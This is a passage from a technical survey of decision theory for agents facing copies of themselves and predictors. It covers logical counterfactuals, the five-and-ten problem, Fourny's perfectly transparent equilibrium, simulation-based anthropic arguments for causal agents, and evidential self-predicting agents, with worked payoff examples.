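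### Logical counterfactuals

Kosoy also hopes to reach these outcomes with agents that never rewrite themselves and that use logical counterfactuals instead of causal ones. A deterministic program has only one output, so supposing that a defecting program cooperates contradicts a mathematical fact. A logical counterfactual is supposed to describe how things would be if that fact were different, and the change would apply to every copy of the program.

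There was no agreed definition of such a counterfactual when *Superrationality in arbitrary games* appeared. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* represents it as a function that takes a sentence and returns the world that would result if the sentence were true, but leaves the function undefined because there was no satisfactory theory. It notes that many proposals either choose the best world, by some measure, in which the sentence is true, or make the sentence true and trace the consequences through a causal graph.

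How an agent treats its copy depends largely on the graph's design. If a single node, the abstract output of program A, determines both players' actions, changing that output changes both actions, as C* does. Changing one player's action does not change the other's if the two actions have separate origins in the graph.

Kosoy sketches an agent that decides in two stages using optimal predictors, the bounded forecasters from earlier sections. In the first stage, the agent estimates its utility conditional on choosing each possible response rule, then picks a rule at random with probabilities set by a thermalizer. In the second, it forecasts the opponent's action and responds according to the rule. This forecast has enough computing time to remove the uncertainty about the result of the opponent's first stage. Kosoy calls the design not entirely natural because the agent has to know which parts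 of the world are opponents.

Estimates of this kind can be unreliable, whether or not they are the right counterfactuals. Let L be 1 on the inputs where the agent chooses a certain rule and 0 on the others. A predictor that is optimal on the inputs where L is 1 might forecast anything where L is 0, which is where the agent needs to know what the rule would have earned.

The estimates are stable if the agent's choice is uncertain enough. Let P_L be an optimal predictor of L whose forecast never falls below some positive number ε, and let P and Q be two optimal predictors of utility on the inputs where L is 1. The argument has three steps:

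1. P and Q nearly agree where L is 1, so the average of L · (P − Q)² is small.
2. By orthogonality, the errors of P_L don't correlate noticeably with (P − Q)². The average of P_L · (P − Q)² is therefore small as well.
3. Since P_L is at least ε, the average of (P − Q)² over all inputs is at most the average in step 2 divided by ε.

If the average in step 2 is 0.001 and ε is 0.1, the mean squared difference is at most 0.01, including on inputs where the agent doesn't choose the rule. As the allowed errors shrink, ε must not shrink so fast that dividing by it makes this bound too large.

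This condition ensures that the predictors agree, but not that they have found a suitable counterfactual. In the example of the disease and the habit, two predictors could agree perfectly that people who give up the habit are healthier.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that is certain it won't take an action can badly misjudge that action's value. Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and evaluates each option by its expected utility conditional on choosing it. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, choosing the $10 has probability 0, so the conditional expectation for the $10 is undefined. A predictor could return any number for it, including one lower than 5. The agent would then take the $5, as it had expected to.

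Causal agents don't have this problem, because their counterfactual is defined for every action, even those they never take. Computing C(take $10) gives $10.

Conditional oracles also allow an evidential agent to avoid the problem. They extend Taylor's correlated version of reflective oracles, in which a joint distribution determines the answers to all queries. The agent asks the oracle whether a good outcome is more likely conditional on one action or on the other. Roughly, a distribution over oracles is acceptable only if two sequences of distributions converge to it. Distributions in the first sequence give every possible set of answers positive probability, and those in the second give answers that are correct for the first.

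In every distribution in the first sequence, the agent takes the $10 with positive probability. The expected payoff conditional on taking it is therefore well defined and equals $10, so the agent should always take the $10, including in the limit. Certainty that the agent will take the $5 is not an acceptable solution, because even a small doubt about it would lead the agent to take the $10.

These agents evaluate an action by holding the distribution over oracles fixed and conditioning on the action. Their play against a copy depends on whether both copies make the same query. If both act on the answer to a single shared query, their actions always match, so they cooperate. If they make separate queries about their own payoffs, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be acceptable. Cooperation is stable if the small deviations in nearby distributions usually occur together, and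 defection is stable if they occur independently.

The same dependence on unlikely deviations causes trouble when there are more than two actions. One construction divides the agent into two parts. The first part either stops, for a utility of 0, or passes control to the second part, which chooses between 0.5 and 1. Suppose that in the nearby distributions, the first part stops in 60% of the rare cases in which the second would choose 1. Conditional on choosing 1, the second part expects only 0.4, so it chooses 0.5. In the limit, the first part never stops and the second always chooses 0.5. The agent gets half the utility it could easily have got, because of an irrational threat that it never carries out.

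### Predictions that would still have been correct

Fourny uses counterfactuals, as CDT does, but rejects the assumption that the prediction would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. In his account, the prediction would have changed too and still been correct, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Fourny argues that the usual statement of the problem doesn't determine which counterfactual applies, and that causal theorists therefore add an assumption when they hold the contents of the opaque box fixed.

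For games, Fourny assumes that all players are rational and know one another's strategies in every possible world. A player who considers another action still takes both as given, but the opponents' actions may change. The perfectly transparent equilibrium is the outcome that survives repeated elimination under these assumptions. It applies to games in which players don't randomize and no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

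In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees each player at least 0.25, so a player who foresaw a payoff of 0 would have defected. This eliminates both outcomes where only one player defects. With those gone, cooperating guarantees 0.75. This eliminates mutual defection, which pays only 0.25, and leaves mutual cooperation.

The method also works in asymmetric games. Fourny gives the following example, in which player 1 chooses the row.

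| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Player 1 can guarantee 5 by choosing F, and player 2 can guarantee 3 by choosing C. Only (D, A), (F, B) and (F, C) give both players at least that much. Among these outcomes, player 1 can guarantee 6 by choosing D, and player 2 can guarantee 8 by choosing A. Only (D, A) meets both of these higher minimums, with payoffs of 6 and 8. The game's Nash equilibrium is (F, C), which gives 5 and 6. A causal player 1 would not stay at D, because switching to F would raise its payoff from 6 to 7 if player 2 kept choosing A.

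Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. But some games have none. Suppose driver 1 gets 4 if both drivers keep left and 3 if both keep right, while driver 2 gets 3 and 4 respectively. If they keep to different sides, they crash. One driver then gets 2 and the other gets 1, and which driver gets 1 depends on who kept left. The first round eliminates the crashes. Driver 1 can then guarantee 4 by keeping left, and driver 2 can guarantee 4 by keeping right. No outcome gives 4 to both, so the second round eliminates the two remaining outcomes.

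Whether such counterfactuals are appropriate depends on why the predictions are correct. An exact copy would have chosen differently if the agent's program had been different. But it is a very strong assumption that two unrelated players would each have foreseen the other's change of mind. Fourny replies that the players only need to believe this, and suggests that a person who expects others to foresee every betrayal is less likely to betray them.

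### Agents that may be inside a simulation

A causal agent might also take one box without giving up causal counterfactuals. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far this idea goes. Suppose the agent gives probability one half to being in the simulation. There, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. In the real choice, taking one box costs $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

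0.5 · $1,000,000 − 0.5 · $1,000 = $499,500.

The agent compares actions at one place at a time and holds fixed what it does everywhere else, so it never supposes that a single choice changes both the prediction and the real action.

We can model a predictor that is only 75% accurate as one that tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. The agent can then reasonably assign either of two probabilities to being in the simulation. If it keeps the coin's odds at one half and divides the probability of tails equally between the simulation and the real choice, it gets 1/4. If it counts every expected instance of itself equally, it gets 1/3. A causal agent takes one box with either probability.

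The same reasoning can justify cooperation with a copy. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be player 1 or the copy, but cares about player 1's payoff in either case. If it is player 1, cooperating lowers that payoff by 0.25. If it is the copy, cooperating raises it by 0.75. The average gain is 0.25. A copy that cared only about its own payoff would have no such reason to cooperate.

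Cooper and colleagues then consider more complicated cases, in which other parts of the world respond to the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility in advance, conditional on the agent following it. If small changes in the probabilities have smooth effects, this policy is always compatible with CDT, given suitable beliefs about where the agent is. The compatible policies are exactly those for which a small shift towards any one action would not raise this expected utility.

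This condition also lets in bad policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays against her twin Theodora, who decides twice and doesn't remember the first decision. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

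F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave this way if, each time, she simulated Dorothea three times, copied the majority choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea would assign probability 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies are compatible with CDT.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected utility in advance |
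|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available. The second is the worst possible, but it also passes because her expected utility is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum. Beliefs about simulation thus allow a causal agent to follow the best policy but do not ensure that it will.

The approach also requires the agent to identify freely with others. If it considered only the places where everything looks as it does now, twins with differently colored shoes could each rule out being the other, and the argument for cooperation would fail. Even generous beliefs may not be enough when the dependence isn't continuous, for example if another player's behavior changes abruptly once the agent is certain to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which no reasonable beliefs make the best policy compatible with CDT. They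 count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that may exist, expects that copy to respond to its choice, and gives no probability to situations that never arise.

### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces causal reasoning with evidential reasoning. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent will act and how everything else will respond. After every step, the agent updates these beliefs on both its own action and what it observed, whereas a causal version would update only on the observations.

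When the agent considers an action, it holds fixed its prior beliefs and everything that has happened so far. It then treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose the agent thinks that the other player is a copy with probability s and otherwise makes an unrelated choice, and that its own action is not evidence about which of these is true. Cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by s, so it changes the agent's expected payoff by

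0.75s − 0.25.

The agent cooperates if s is above one third. Against a certain copy, it gains 0.5 by cooperating.

Self-AIXI, the self-predicting agent from the previous section, keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about its surroundings. It can use its latest action to predict its own later actions, but not those of a similar player. The agents here have joint beliefs about themselves and their surroundings, so they can learn that players with a common origin or similar methods tend to act alike. If their prior gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, it also gives more weight to universes with such similarities, because a program that occurs twice needs to be described only once.

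These agents also face the five-and-ten problem, since they condition on actions they may be certain not to take. The framework therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning a prior that gives every possible history nonzero probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

Planning over an endless future is impractical, so the framework also describes an agent that, like Self-AIXI, looks one step ahead and relies on its forecast of its own later actions. As it learns that it keeps choosing better actions, its forecasts come to include its own future improvement. Under further assumptions, it eventually acts like an agent that plans over the whole future. According to the paper, evidential reasoning is preferable because it opens new routes to cooperation and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities but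 don't easily support causal interventions.

If the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, their forecasts of themselves and of one another become accurate, and they converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the other agents' choices. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to be right about these relations, and convergence to it needs further conditions.

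This difference matters because players learn only from what happens. Two agents may cooperate in every round because each expects the other to defect whenever it defects itself. Their forecasts of cooperation are accurate, but since neither ever defects, neither finds out whether the other would have defected too.
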